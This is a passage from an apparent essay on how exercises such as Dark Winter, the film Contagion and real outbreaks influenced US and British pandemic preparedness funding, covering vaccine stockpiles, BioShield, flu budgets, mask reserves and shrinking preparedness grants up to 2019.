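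The scale of vaccine purchasing increased after the exercise. By March 2002 the manufacturer Acambis was under contract for 209 million doses, and Pitt Med later put the national supply at 300 million, enough for everyone. The purchase met a complaint in the exercise's script, in which politicians of both parties attack the government for not having enough vaccine for the whole population.

### The vaccination campaign of 2003

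On 13 December 2002, the White House announced that it would start vaccinating people against smallpox before any attack. About half a million military personnel would have to take the vaccine, and the government hoped that about as many health workers would volunteer. Scientific American reported that later phases were meant to bring the total to 10.5 million people. The exercise had supported this idea. Nunn had told Congress that nobody could expect emergency workers to face smallpox, or risk bringing it home to their families, unless they had been vaccinated well in advance.

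The military programme went largely as planned. The civilian one had reached 38,257 health workers, less than 8% of the goal, when it ended in June 2003. Several hospitals refused to take part because the vaccine contains a live virus, and many people doubted that an attack was likely. The CDC then reported more than 50 heart complications, many of them heart inflammation, which the vaccine can cause.

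In Dark Winter, people had fought over the vaccine. The players faced a smallpox outbreak, so they easily accepted a small risk from vaccination. Inglesby's briefing put serious complications, some possibly fatal, at perhaps one in 5,000. A nurse in 2003 faced the same kind of risk for protection against a disease that nobody had caught in 25 years. The players had practised rationing a vaccine that everyone wanted, which was poor preparation for persuading healthy people to take it.

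The Institute of Medicine criticised the campaign in August 2003 for its cost and for neglecting other defences, such as surveillance. In 2005 it found that administration officials had overruled scientific advice on how many people to vaccinate, and that the CDC had not explained why the campaign was needed. But it credited the campaign with making the country better prepared for sudden outbreaks, such as that of monkeypox in 2003.

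### Project BioShield

The stockpile and the campaign dealt with a vaccine that already existed. Companies had little reason to develop medical countermeasures against most other biological weapons, because the government might be the only customer and might never buy. Project BioShield, which Congress passed in 2004, set aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that the government could promise to buy such products before they were finished. It also let regulators authorise unlicensed products in an emergency.

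Dark Winter had included a version of this problem. At the last meeting, Nunn announced that factories could soon make 12 million doses a month of an unlicensed vaccine that nobody had tested in people. The resemblance is only partial, because BioShield covered many threats besides smallpox, including anthrax and chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

### The exercise or the attacks

Dark Winter came before the large vaccine order, the campaign and BioShield, so it could have influenced all three. It can't have started the production of new smallpox vaccine, because the CDC had already ordered 40 million doses. At most it helped to make that order five times as large.

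There is better testimony about Dark Winter's influence than there is for most exercises. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to it several times, according to Scientific American, and cited it in *War President*, a chapter of his memoirs. Cheney asked to hear about it. Neither fact shows that the exercise changed a decision. The claim that the order followed the briefing comes from the organisers' side. Barrett says the White House briefings won support for the vaccination campaign, but his source is SourceWatch, a wiki.

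In Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*, Inglesby said that Dark Winter, the later smallpox exercise Atlantic Storm and the fresh memory of the 2001 attacks had together encouraged Congress to act. In the same article, J. Stephen Morrison, of the think tank that Hamre ran, questioned whether simulations alone could ever get policymakers to pay for public health.

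There is a strong case that the attacks, more than the exercise, drew attention to bioterrorism. In the eleven weeks between the exercise and 11 September, the organisers alarmed few people, by Pitt Med's account, even though they had a former senator, a serving governor and a frightening video. The anthrax letters followed within weeks of 11 September. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* describes how the letters brought a subject once confined to narrow policy circles into the news constantly. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a comparison of American and South Korean policy, treats 11 September and the letters as twin focusing events that made counterterrorism the top priority in Washington. Both meet even Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, since people died.

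The first anthrax case, however, became public in early October, after Cheney's briefing. If Pitt Med has the dates right, the vaccine order that followed the briefing was a response to 11 September and perhaps to the exercise, but not to the letters. Dark Winter could also explain why the government spent so much on smallpox in particular. The attacks don't explain this, because the hijackers used aeroplanes, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person and responds to antibiotics.

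The people behind Dark Winter are another possible explanation for the vaccination campaign, since they could have pressed for smallpox vaccine without any exercise. At a meeting in 1999, the government's biodefence experts had already agreed unanimously that smallpox was the main biological threat. Henderson became an adviser to the health secretary, and Jerome Hauer, who had played the head of FEMA in the exercise, was an assistant secretary at the health department by 2002, as The Nation's *Waiting for Bioterror* recounts. The campaign may also have been a response to Iraq. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein had smallpox, and they began vaccinating soldiers three months before the invasion. Dark Winter's script had also pointed to Iraq as the likely attacker, which Barrett criticises as a political agenda built into the exercise.

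The most likely explanation is that the attacks produced the money and the will to spend it, while Dark Winter helped a well-placed group of experts direct some of that money towards smallpox. The evidence for this is fairly good for the size of the vaccine order, weaker for the 2003 campaign and thin for BioShield.

The civilian vaccination campaign ended within months. The smallpox vaccine was still in the Strategic National Stockpile at the start of 2020, but it was no use against a coronavirus. Regulators were able to use BioShield's emergency powers for Covid-19 tests and vaccines. Dark Winter's organisers had also reported that American hospitals had no surge capacity, and none of the three programmes addressed this.

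## Pandemic influenza plans and the swine flu of 2009

By January 2005 Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, two of Dark Winter's designers, were working for the Center for Biosecurity, part of the University of Pittsburgh's medical system. They took their warning to foreign governments as well with a new tabletop exercise, Atlantic Storm, in which former ministers and officials from Europe and North America met in Washington and played national leaders. In the scenario, terrorists had released smallpox in six cities, from Istanbul to Los Angeles, and the number of cases rose from 51 to 3,320 in about four and a half hours. Countries short of vaccine wanted the others to share, but the players became less willing to do so as cases appeared at home. They looked to WHO to coordinate everything, although it had neither the staff nor the money. Critics objected, as they had to Dark Winter, that smallpox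 spread faster in the script than it had in history.

The BBC's *Newsnight* reported on the exercise three days later. The organisers' recommendations also covered fast-moving natural pandemics, according to their page about the exercise, the Center for Health Security's *Atlantic Storm*. Large sums for natural pandemics followed within a year, but they were for influenza, and there are better explanations for them than a smallpox exercise.

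### Bird flu and a book about 1918

In 1997 a bird flu virus called H5N1 killed six people in Asia. By 1 November 2005 WHO had counted 122 human cases and 62 deaths, according to Capital News Service's *Bush asks for 7 billion for flu pandemic plan* (2005). The victims had been in contact with birds, but scientists feared that the virus would mutate and spread easily between people.

In the summer of 2005, President George W. Bush took John Barry's *The Great Influenza*, a history of the 1918 pandemic, on holiday to his ranch in Texas. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, recalled in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that he gave her the book and said, "Look, this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy." Townsend was already busy with terrorism, hurricanes and wildfires, and had her doubts. Bush replied that a pandemic might not come while they were in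 office, but the country needed the plan anyway.

The evidence that the book influenced Bush is unusually good, and it doesn't depend on memories from 2020. In October 2005 Bush said publicly that the book had heightened his concern, according to the Los Angeles Times' *President Cites Flu Epidemic Risk, Suggests Role for Troops*. The next month a Philadelphia Inquirer editorial, quoted in The Week's *Avian Flu*, said the book had "jolted him into action".

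The timing weakens the case for the book's influence, because Bush's administration was already requesting money for pandemic preparations before he read it in August 2005. According to the Congressional Research Service report *Pandemic Influenza* (2007), the administration first asked for $100 million for pandemic vaccine supplies in February 2003, and asked again a year later. In October 2004 production failed at a plant that supplied half of the country's injectable flu vaccine, causing a national shortage. In July 2005 the White House requested $150 million for antiviral drugs and trial H5N1 vaccines, on top of $120 million it had already sought for the coming year.

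So Barry's book may have helped to enlarge the programme, though it didn't start it. By November the $270 million for the coming year had grown to $3.2 billion for the health department alone, about 12 times as much. In those few months Hurricane Katrina had also raised doubts about the country's readiness for any disaster, and H5N1 had spread to Europe. The Senate had approved a record sum for flu in September, according to TIME's *Bush v bird flu*, well before Bush announced his plan. The book probably explains why the president took up the subject himself when his staff had other worries, but it is impossible to say how much of the money it explains.

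The book was also harder to dismiss than Dark Winter, whose assumptions a sceptic could attack, because it was a history of the 1918 pandemic, which killed an estimated 675,000 Americans. Bush read the book while a related virus was killing about half of the people known to have caught it. No novel or exercise in the years before Covid-19 had such support from real events.

### What Congress paid for

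On 1 November 2005 Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion. His *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives Requesting Funds* (2005) set three goals: detect and contain outbreaks abroad, stockpile vaccines and antiviral drugs while speeding up new vaccine technology, and prepare federal, state and local authorities for outbreaks at home. The Office of Management and Budget (2005), the White House's budget office, put $251 million towards detection and containment and $6.242 billion towards vaccines and drugs. That left about $640 million for everything else. Dawn's *Bush seeks $7.1bn for bird flu fight* (2005) lists $2.8 billion for new vaccine technology, $1.2 billion for 20 million more doses of H5N1 vaccine and $1 billion for antivirals.

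About 87% of the request was therefore for medical countermeasures, with little for surveillance or surge capacity. This made sense for influenza, since manufacturers already knew how to make flu vaccines and some drugs worked against the disease. It was less useful against a virus that had no existing vaccine or effective drugs.

Congress granted $3.8 billion in December 2005 and $2.3 billion in June 2006, a total of $6.1 billion, or 85% of Bush's request. The December sum was smaller than he wanted mainly because Congress declined to pay for 2007 and 2008 in advance. The table shows the money Congress set aside for the health department's work on pandemic flu, in millions of dollars.

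| Fiscal year | Regular budget | Emergency money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2005 | 99 | 83 | 182 |
| 2006 | 63 | 5,620 | 5,683 |
| 2007 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The drop in 2007 was less serious than it looks, because the $2.3 billion voted in June 2006 was the amount the administration had wanted for 2007. But the final instalment, $1.16 billion for 2008, had still not arrived by November 2007. Congress had tried to add $625 million that spring in a war-spending bill, which Bush vetoed. Congress dropped the money from the replacement bill after the administration objected to treating flu preparedness as an emergency. In November Bush vetoed the regular health budget, which contained another $764 million for pandemic flu. Both bills were mostly about other things, which was part of the problem. Once the emergency faded, a programme paid for with emergency money needed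 a new place in the budget.

Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS but had no human cases of H5N1, also raised its spending on bird flu and pandemic preparedness and then cut it before swine flu appeared. Spending rose from $14.5 million in 2004 to $57 million in 2007 and fell to $22.5 million in 2008, according to estimates in *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* (Hanvoravongchai, Adisasmito and colleagues, 2010).

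The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 was meant to provide something more permanent. Project BioShield had promised companies a buyer for finished products, but many lacked the money to finish one. The Act set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to pay them in stages during development. It also made an assistant secretary for preparedness and response responsible for overseeing BARDA and coordinating the Strategic National Stockpile, and it required an annual review of the stockpile. The National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016) describes these provisions in its legal history. The Act applied to natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and the assistant secretary's office still existed in 2020. But the annual review could only identify what was missing, and buying it still required funding.

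### Global Tempest

Bush's Cabinet rehearsed its response to a pandemic, and the military's National Defense University ran influenza war games for senior people from federal agencies, Congress and the Pentagon. Margaret McCown began the university's series in 2006 with a game called Global Tempest and continued it for two years. In each game, a deadly new flu was spreading around the world, and the players tried and failed to keep it out of the United States.

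The players worried about ventilators and hospital beds. They also saw that workers without sick leave would find it hard to stay at home, and that the timing of school closures would matter. The government had put most of its money into vaccines and drugs, but by the end of the series the players were spending more of their time on what to do if these failed or came late.

Planners in the administration were working on the same question. Donald Henderson, a veteran of smallpox eradication, objected to basing policy on computer models because nobody knew how people would behave if schools closed for weeks or months. The planners went ahead with a model that had begun as a high-school student's science project. This account comes from Joe Nocera and Bethany McLean's book *The Big Fail*, as retold on the economics blog EconLog, whose author sides firmly with Henderson. Henderson's doubt was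 reasonable, but it left open what a mayor should do while waiting for a vaccine.

The war games began after Congress had approved the first large sum, so they can't have caused it, and they didn't sustain the funding either. In Michigan Public's *Years Before The Pandemic, War Games Predicted A 'Global Tempest'*, McCown said that pandemics may not have become less important, but "other national security issues kind of crowded attention more". The country was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its security agencies were looking for terrorists. Senator Pat Roberts, who took part in the games and had chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, said he had repeatedly pressed the CIA to give outbreaks a higher priority, but "you could never get it in the top 10".

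Dark Winter's organisers could present smallpox as a form of terrorism, which already had Washington's attention, but influenza had no enemy behind it. McCown's players were often the right people, and some came away alarmed, but they went back to jobs in which war and terrorism took priority.

### A mild pandemic

The pandemic that came in spring 2009 was caused by a new H1N1 virus, soon known as swine flu, rather than by H5N1. Doctors first identified it in Mexico and the United States. It spread widely but killed a small proportion of those it infected, partly because many older people had some immunity from an earlier, similar strain. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19, gives an estimate of 284,000 deaths worldwide and an official count of 457 in Britain. The CDC estimated that more than 12,000 Americans died. Before the pandemic,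 one estimate had put American deaths from a medium-sized outbreak, without vaccines or drugs, at 89,000 to 207,000.

Some of the earlier spending helped. In 2004 the health department had used pandemic money to secure a year-round supply of the eggs in which manufacturers grow flu vaccine. In 2009 officials drew on reserve supplies of eggs to make the new vaccine in large quantities, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, a later review. The same review describes health departments that struggled to track absences from school and work, measure local vaccination rates and answer people who distrusted the vaccine. The emergency money was never meant to repair those basic services.

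There was more praise than criticism at the time. The New Republic's *Maybe Bush Did Read All Those Books* quotes a New York Times article in which Jeffrey Levi, who ran the health advocacy group Trust for America's Health, spoke of "a payoff of the original investment" by the Bush administration. He had a point, but the virus was too mild to show whether hospitals could cope with several times as many patients.

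### The masks that nobody replaced

Swine flu also used up supplies. *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* reports that in 2006 the government used flu funding to stockpile 104 million N95 respirators, which are close-fitting masks that filter out most airborne particles, and 52 million simpler face masks. Health workers might need 1.7 to 3.5 billion N95s in a severe pandemic, so those respirators would have covered 3% to 6% of the need.

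In 2009 hospitals ordered far more masks than they were using, in case the pandemic got worse, and the backlog of orders grew to two or three years. The stockpile's managers sent out about three-quarters of their N95s, or 85.1 million by the National Academies' count, in the stockpile's largest deployment up to then.

Several groups asked for replacements. The mask manufacturers' trade association, which had an obvious interest, called for "immediate action" in mid-2009, and the association of state health officials made a similar appeal in 2010. In early 2020 the stockpile held 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million that had expired, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. That total of 17 million was less than the roughly 19 million that would have been left if nobody had bought any N95s after 2006.

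Budget cuts are part of the explanation. In 2011 the Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile, about 10% more than the year before, partly to replace what swine flu had used. The news organisation ProPublica followed the request through Congress. Republicans had just won the House on a promise to cut spending, and their bill offered $522.5 million. The final figure was $534 million, $121 million less than the request and 10% below the previous year's budget. Further cuts followed. Denny Rehberg, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible, later said that there were always more needs than money.

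The stockpile's managers also chose to put drugs ahead of masks. When Rehberg asked how a smaller budget would not harm preparedness, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, answered that the CDC would give priority to replacing expiring products such as smallpox vaccine and anthrax treatments. Without government orders the makers of such products might have stopped production, while masks were on sale everywhere. This was a sensible use of a short budget unless the whole world wanted masks in the same month, as happens in a pandemic. Replacing the bioterrorism products bought in the years after Dark Winter also took money that could have gone on masks.

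American budget politics cannot fully explain why mask reserves ran down, because Australia's national stockpile also shrank, from 40 million masks during the 2009 pandemic to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*. American hospitals and local health authorities also struggled to maintain their own reserves. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* describes N95s expiring five years after swine flu, with replacements likely to cost many millions of dollars. Stockpiled masks have to be replaced every few years, and the expense is hard to justify when the last pandemic was mild.

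### After a false alarm

In Europe, critics complained that governments had done too much. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, accused WHO and others of wasting public money and spreading unjustified fear. Some critics suspected that drug companies had influenced WHO's decision to declare a pandemic. In 2011 a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, found no evidence of this. It also concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, but that finding got much less attention than the accusations.

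Hallett describes the danger as one of "crying wolf". Better surveillance finds more outbreaks, most of which come to little, and people who have heard several alarms for nothing stop trusting them. It is reasonable to lower one's estimate a little after a mild event. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the experts are reliable, so that half of the pandemics they warn about prove severe, or alarmist, so that only one in 20 does. These numbers are invented, but they show the size of the effect:

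chance that the next one is severe = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 27.5%

After one mild pandemic, the official should put the chance that the experts are reliable at 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.475), or about 34%. The chance that the next pandemic is severe then falls by a quarter, to about 21%. If expected losses fell by the same proportion, the National Academy of Medicine's $4.5 billion a year would have to prevent 10% of them, rather than 7.5%, to pay for itself. That would still be a good bargain, so a single mild pandemic justified a little more scepticism but did not justify going a decade without new masks.

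The mild pandemic also provided almost no evidence for or against the H5N1 warning that had led to the funding. H5N1 was as deadly in 2010 as in 2005, but it had not evolved to spread between people.

Pulse's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic* reported Hallett's finding, in her inquiry, that swine flu had lulled the British government "into a false sense of security". BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* explains this as a belief that the next pandemic would be mild too. That doesn't quite fit the official plan, the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* of 2011. In its worst case, half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those people would die, which Hallett calculates as up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020.

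They seem to have become too confident about their response instead. An official review of the swine flu response by Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, had recommended above all that ministers work out early in a pandemic how to keep their actions proportionate to the risk. This was a natural lesson to draw from a pandemic that had killed fewer people than expected. In its 2011 strategy, the government promised a proportionate response but gave little thought to how it might stop a severe virus from spreading. The health department did not update the strategy before Covid-19.

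## Contagion and the shrinking of US preparedness budgets, 2011 to 2017

*Contagion*, Steven Soderbergh's film about a pandemic that kills millions, opened in the United States on 9 September 2011. It had famous actors, a budget of about $60 million and advice from leading scientists. Two days later, on the tenth anniversary of the 11 September attacks, it was the most popular film in the country. Swine flu had faded by then, and the preparedness funding that had followed the anthrax letters and bird flu was shrinking. The film was therefore a good test of whether a drama could reverse that decline on its own.

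### Made to be believed

In *'Contagion' makers discuss the facts in their fiction*, an il manifesto interview from the first months of Covid-19, the screenwriter, Scott Burns, recalled that he had been uneasy about *Outbreak*, especially its science and ending. He told Soderbergh that he would write a pandemic film only if it could be accurate. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, agreed to help on the same condition. *New movie puts public health, infectious disease in spotlight* (Krisberg, 2011) reports that Lipkin designed the film's virus from the genetic sequences of known viruses, advised on the plot, sets and dialogue, and helped the actors pass as scientists.

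Larry Brilliant, an epidemiologist who had worked on eradicating smallpox, was another adviser. Laurie Garrett, who wrote about public health at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, helped with the politics. She warned against "any illusions of the readiness of industry", thinking of H5N1, which killed the eggs that flu vaccine makers rely on. The film's virus is also too lethal to grow in a laboratory at first, which delays work on a vaccine.

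The film's makers hoped for different things from their audience. Burns told The World, an American radio programme, in 2014 that he had wanted to get people "past fear and paranoia" and back to science. Garrett wanted them to "push our leaders for preparedness". Lipkin said they had made the film hoping to prevent a pandemic, BBC's *Covid* reported in 2021. The film could achieve what Burns wanted without creating the public pressure on leaders that Garrett wanted, because a calm and well-informed public might behave sensibly in an outbreak without asking Congress for anything.

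Health organisations used the release of *Contagion* to talk about preparedness funding. Krisberg's article in the American Public Health Association's newspaper reported that federal funding for public health preparedness had fallen by 27% between 2005 and 2010. President Obama's proposed budget for 2012 would also have ended funding for the centres that did preparedness research and training.

McQueston (2011) was more direct in a blog post, also called *Contagion*, for the Center for Global Development, another think tank. McQueston asked readers to help protect the CDC programme that investigates new outbreaks, and hoped for a free screening for Congress. The programme had cost $37.8 million in 2010 and faced a cut of almost $10 million. McQueston also claimed that the country spent less than 2% as much on investigating new diseases as the film cost to produce. That is true only of the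 $1 million budgeted for the programme's operations centre. The whole programme cost about 63% as much as the film.

### What the film gets right and what it makes easy

*Contagion* shows more of the everyday work of public health than *Outbreak* does. CDC investigators trace the contacts of the first patients, which Burns had learned about from the agency's scientists. One investigator, played by Kate Winslet, explains the reproduction number to local officials at a whiteboard. She gives smallpox a value of over three, far below the ten used in Dark Winter.

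The film also shows people fighting over a scarce vaccine and a blogger who promotes a useless homeopathic remedy. The government hands out the vaccine by lottery, which Burns invented because nobody could tell him who would get the doses after emergency workers, the armed forces and officials.

*'Contagion' All Too Real* (2011), a Washington Times review by a former US biopreparedness official, called the film's vaccine lottery somewhat unrealistic, since the government already had priority lists, but its portrayal of the government's role fairly accurate. The review drew four lessons from the film: foreign governments may not cooperate, public employees may not turn up, distributing a vaccine is harder than making one, and irresponsible celebrities may scare people away from it. Garrett had hoped that viewers would demand preparedness, but none of these lessons concerned a shortage of money,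 tests or masks. One of the review's proposed remedies was to limit trade unions at the Department of Homeland Security.

The film understates some of the difficulties of responding to a pandemic. Its American officials are mostly capable and selfless, and a blogger spreads the false information. In 2020 Burns complained that people in the federal government were spreading false information too. Lipkin blamed the slow start of American testing on the CDC's lack of staff and resources, which plays little part in the plot.

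In the film, a vaccine arrives within months, after a scientist skips the usual trials and injects herself. The speed was less far-fetched than it looked, as British regulators approved the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine on 30 December 2020, about a year after scientists had found the Covid-19 virus. But companies first had to run large trials to learn whether their vaccines worked, and governments had to help pay for factories before anyone knew the results. Lipkin called manufacture and distribution "a billion-dollar proposition".

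Washington had already funded vaccines more generously than any other part of preparedness. In real outbreaks, state and local health departments do much of the contact tracing, but their federal funding had been falling for years.

### Two shrinking grants

Two federal grants helped states and cities prepare for emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness agreement funds health departments, which use the money to employ epidemiologists, laboratory staff and field investigators. The Hospital Preparedness Program supports regional coalitions of hospitals, ambulance services and health departments.

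Both grants grew after the attacks of 2001, but the one for hospitals started much smaller. In 2002, Congress set aside $2.9 billion for the health department's work against bioterrorism and gave hospitals $135 million of it, or less than 5%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The table shows both grants at the beginning, middle and end of the period, in millions of dollars. The second and fourth columns of figures convert them to 2019 prices using the US consumer price index.

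| Fiscal year | Health departments | In 2019 prices | Hospitals | In 2019 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 940 | 1,336 | 135 | 192 |
| 2003 | 939 | 1,304 | 515 | 716 |
| 2004 | 934 | 1,265 | 515 | 697 |
| 2013 | 584 | 641 | 332 | 364 |
| 2016 | 651 | 693 | 255 | 272 |
| 2018 | 670 | 682 | 265 | 269 |
| 2019 | 675 | 675 | 265 | 265 |

The health department figures for 2002 and 2019 come from Farberman, McKillop and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System*, a report by the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. The figures for 2013 come from West Virginia DHHR's *FY2013 PHEP Funding*, and those for 2016 from HSToday, a security news site. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2018) gives $670 million for health departments in 2018, and HHS's *PHSSEF Operating Plan 2019* (2019)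 gives the last two hospital figures. The 2003 figure for health departments excludes a one-time $100 million for smallpox vaccination. The 2013 figures are awards to states and cities, which tend to be a little lower than what Congress appropriates, and this explains part of that year's dip.

Health departments' grant fell 28% between 2002 and 2019 before inflation, and 49% after it. Hospitals' grant fell 49% from 2003 before inflation, and 63% after it. Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program* (2021) gives almost the same figure for hospitals by 2021, a 62% cut, from $515 million in 2003 (equivalent to $741.4 million after inflation) to $280 million.

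The CDC's overall budget shrank much less. McKillop and Ilakkuvan (2019), in an earlier edition of Farberman's report, found that it fell by 10% after inflation between 2010 and 2019. Trust for America's Health (2021) put the fall at only 2% between 2012 and 2021. Congress kept funding most public health work at roughly the old rate while letting the preparedness grants lose about half their value or more.

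The effects of the cuts are harder to determine. According to Trust for America's Health (2019), federal officials found that hospital coalitions took longer to build their capabilities and could not sustain their progress. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* adds that a smaller grant gave the coalitions less leverage over hospital managers who were reluctant to take part. Health departments also lost the kind of staff that contact tracing depends on. Local departments lost more than 51,000 jobs between 2008 and 2017, according to *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations*, and the state workforce shrank by another 7% between 2016 and 2019.

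But much of this evidence comes from groups asking for more money, and some gains made after 2001 survived. *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* also reports that nearly all health departments could by then mobilise staff for an emergency and distribute drugs and vaccines, which they could not do before the attacks.

The hospital grant was also never large enough to buy much surge capacity. About 38,750 organisations belonged to the coalitions in 2018 and 2019, including 84% of the country's acute-care hospitals. Split equally, $265 million would have given each member about $6,800. Even the 2003 grant, in 2019 prices, would have given each only about $18,500. Such sums can pay for plans, training and exercises, but a hospital would need far more to keep spare beds and nurses.

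### Spending caps and the prevention fund

US preparedness funding began to decline well before *Contagion*. Alabama's share of the health department grant, for example, fell from $14.9 million in 2002 to $13 million in 2007, according to the CDC's *Public Health Preparedness*. Fear of terrorism had prompted the grants, but it was fading, and no large attack had renewed it.

In August 2011, about five weeks before *Contagion* opened, Congress settled a dispute over the national debt by capping federal spending for ten years. When it failed to agree on further savings, automatic cuts known as sequestration took effect in 2013. The CDC's core funding dropped that year to $6.28 billion, its lowest between 2011 and 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). In July 2014, Relias Media's *Federal funding drops for hospital disaster preparedness* reported that the two preparedness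 grants, one for hospitals and one for health departments, totaled $840 million, $76 million less than the year before. The whole reduction fell on hospitals, while health departments received slightly more than in 2013.

*Healthcare Preparedness* recounts that a smaller programme, the Metropolitan Medical Response Program, ended after losing its federal funding in 2011, the year *Contagion* was released. Since 1996 it had brought hospitals, police, ambulance services and fire crews together in 127 areas to plan for attacks.

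Congress also took money from a fund that it had created to protect public health from such swings. Obama's health care law of 2010 set up the Prevention and Public Health Fund, which was due to grow from $500 million in 2010 to $2 billion a year from 2015, but Congress repeatedly spent part of the money on other programmes. Figures in *A Funding Crisis for Public Health and Safety* (Lang, Warren and Kulman, 2018) show that the original schedule would have provided $15 billion by the end of 2019, while the later one provided $9.05 billion, about 40% less, with losses starting in 2013.

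The fund was separate from the two preparedness grants, so its losses don't explain why those grants fell. It provided about 12% of the CDC's budget in 2017 and paid for grants to states for controlling infectious diseases. If it had grown as planned, health departments might have had more laboratory staff and investigators available in an emergency.

*Contagion* seems to have done nothing to stop these cuts. Health departments slowly regained a little of their grant after 2013. The increases in 2018 and 2019, for example, more than six years after the film, were only $11.5 million and $5 million. The cuts might have been deeper without the film, but the advocates who tracked these budgets every year don't credit it with preventing any. There is hardly any policy here to apply the five tests to.

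### Ebola money

A real outbreak led to more preparedness funding within months. In 2014 the largest Ebola epidemic on record was spreading in West Africa, and a few patients fell ill or received treatment in the United States. Burns pointed out to The World that doctors had decades of experience with Ebola, and he worried about how the country would cope with a new virus.

That December Congress approved about $5.4 billion in emergency money, more than six times what the two preparedness grants had paid out that year. Much of it was for fighting the epidemic in Africa. Ebola was a focusing event even by Birkland's strict definition, and Congress responded to a few cases in the United States and thousands of deaths abroad with more money than any film or exercise had prompted.

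The emergency Ebola money was temporary. The CDC was still giving some of it to states in 2017, when Lang and colleagues' table of grants had an Ebola column, but McKillop and Ilakkuvan's table for 2018 had none. Funds to strengthen disease control abroad lasted a little longer. In the 2020 budget, Congress replaced expiring global health security money with annual funding and gave hospitals a small increase to continue Ebola training and treatment. The emergency money therefore supported American states for about three years and foreign programmes for about five, and some of the work continued on an ordinary budget.

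The main grants did not benefit in the same way. When the Zika virus spread through the Americas in 2016, Congress was slow to approve emergency funds, and while it waited the CDC took $44 million from the health department grants, nearly 7% of the year's total. Farberman and colleagues explain that repaying such money later doesn't undo the harm, because departments can't easily rehire the people they have let go. Few epidemiologists will leave a secure job for a post that depends on an emergency grant. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes the usual result as a brief rise in resilience, followed by the loss of many of the gains.

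In the 2019 budget, Congress created a small reserve fund for infectious disease emergencies so that the health secretary could act without waiting for a vote. Within days of declaring an emergency over Covid-19, the health department drew $105 million from the fund and warned Congress that it would need much more. The $105 million was about 2% of what Congress had approved for Ebola.

### The second audience

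*Contagion* found a new audience in early 2020, when it was too late to prepare. It rose from 270th to seventh among films on iTunes, il manifesto reported. In March it was the most watched title on HBO, and illegal streaming of it increased fifty-fold. Its stars made a public service announcement about Covid-19, according to KQED's *Scott Z. Burns, Screenwriter for "Contagion," on Predicting a Pandemic*.

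Scrivner's survey that April had found only a weak link between having seen pandemic films and feeling prepared. But Matt Hancock, Britain's health secretary, said that *Contagion* had influenced how he ordered vaccine for the country. *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him to global vaccine scramble* (Grafton-Green, 2021) reports his interview with the radio station LBC on 3 February 2021. Hancock had noticed that the most stressful moment in the film comes after scientists have made the vaccine, when people argue over who gets it first. He said he had therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult. He had also asked early for clinical advice on who should have priority, and published it in August or September 2020 to avoid a row.

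Hancock qualified the story himself, telling LBC that he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice on this". In *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, published in the New Statesman, Stephen Bush (2021) raised a further doubt. For much of 2020, Hancock had been one of the few ministers who consistently expected science to deliver a vaccine, and some colleagues had thought him ridiculous for it. By the time of the interview he had been proved right, but saying so would have drawn attention to the misjudgements of other ministers, including the prime minister. Bush thought the story about a popular film was friendly, harmless and the only answer Hancock could safely give, though he did not call it untrue.

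Britain's vaccine policy fits Contagion fairly well. The country settled its order of priority early, though it based the order on clinical need, whereas the film's government used a lottery. But Britain already had a standing committee of experts to advise on who should receive vaccines, and it would very likely have settled the order early even without the film.

The film explains less of the size of the orders. Two doses for each of Britain's roughly 53 million adults would have been 106 million, and by February 2021 the government had secured 407 million, nearly four times as many. Nobody knew in 2020 which vaccines would work, so it made sense to order several. Other rich countries also ordered more doses than they needed, presumably without being influenced by the film.

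Hancock's account is still the most direct testimony that *Contagion* influenced a government. The film's makers had hoped in 2011 to help prevent a pandemic. If his account is accurate, the film instead helped a minister respond well to one that had already begun, nine years later. Hancock also took a different lesson from the film than Garrett had intended. She wanted audiences to think about fairness and who benefits from science in a disaster. Hancock told LBC that he would not have settled for a contract that let the Oxford vaccine go to other countries before Britain.

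## The British exercises of 2016 and the work left undone

After Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that Britain had already rehearsed a pandemic. Exercise Cygnus, held in October 2016, had exposed serious faults in the country's plans, and a board of officials was working through the lessons. According to Hallett, whose inquiry questioned Hancock in 2023, he found this reassuring because there was "a resourced structure to make it happen".

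For many of the American exercises, it is hard to tell who took the warning seriously. In Britain, ministers took part in Cygnus, accepted its lessons and ordered a programme of work. Hallett's inquiry later obtained the minutes, which show where the work stopped.

### Exercise Alice

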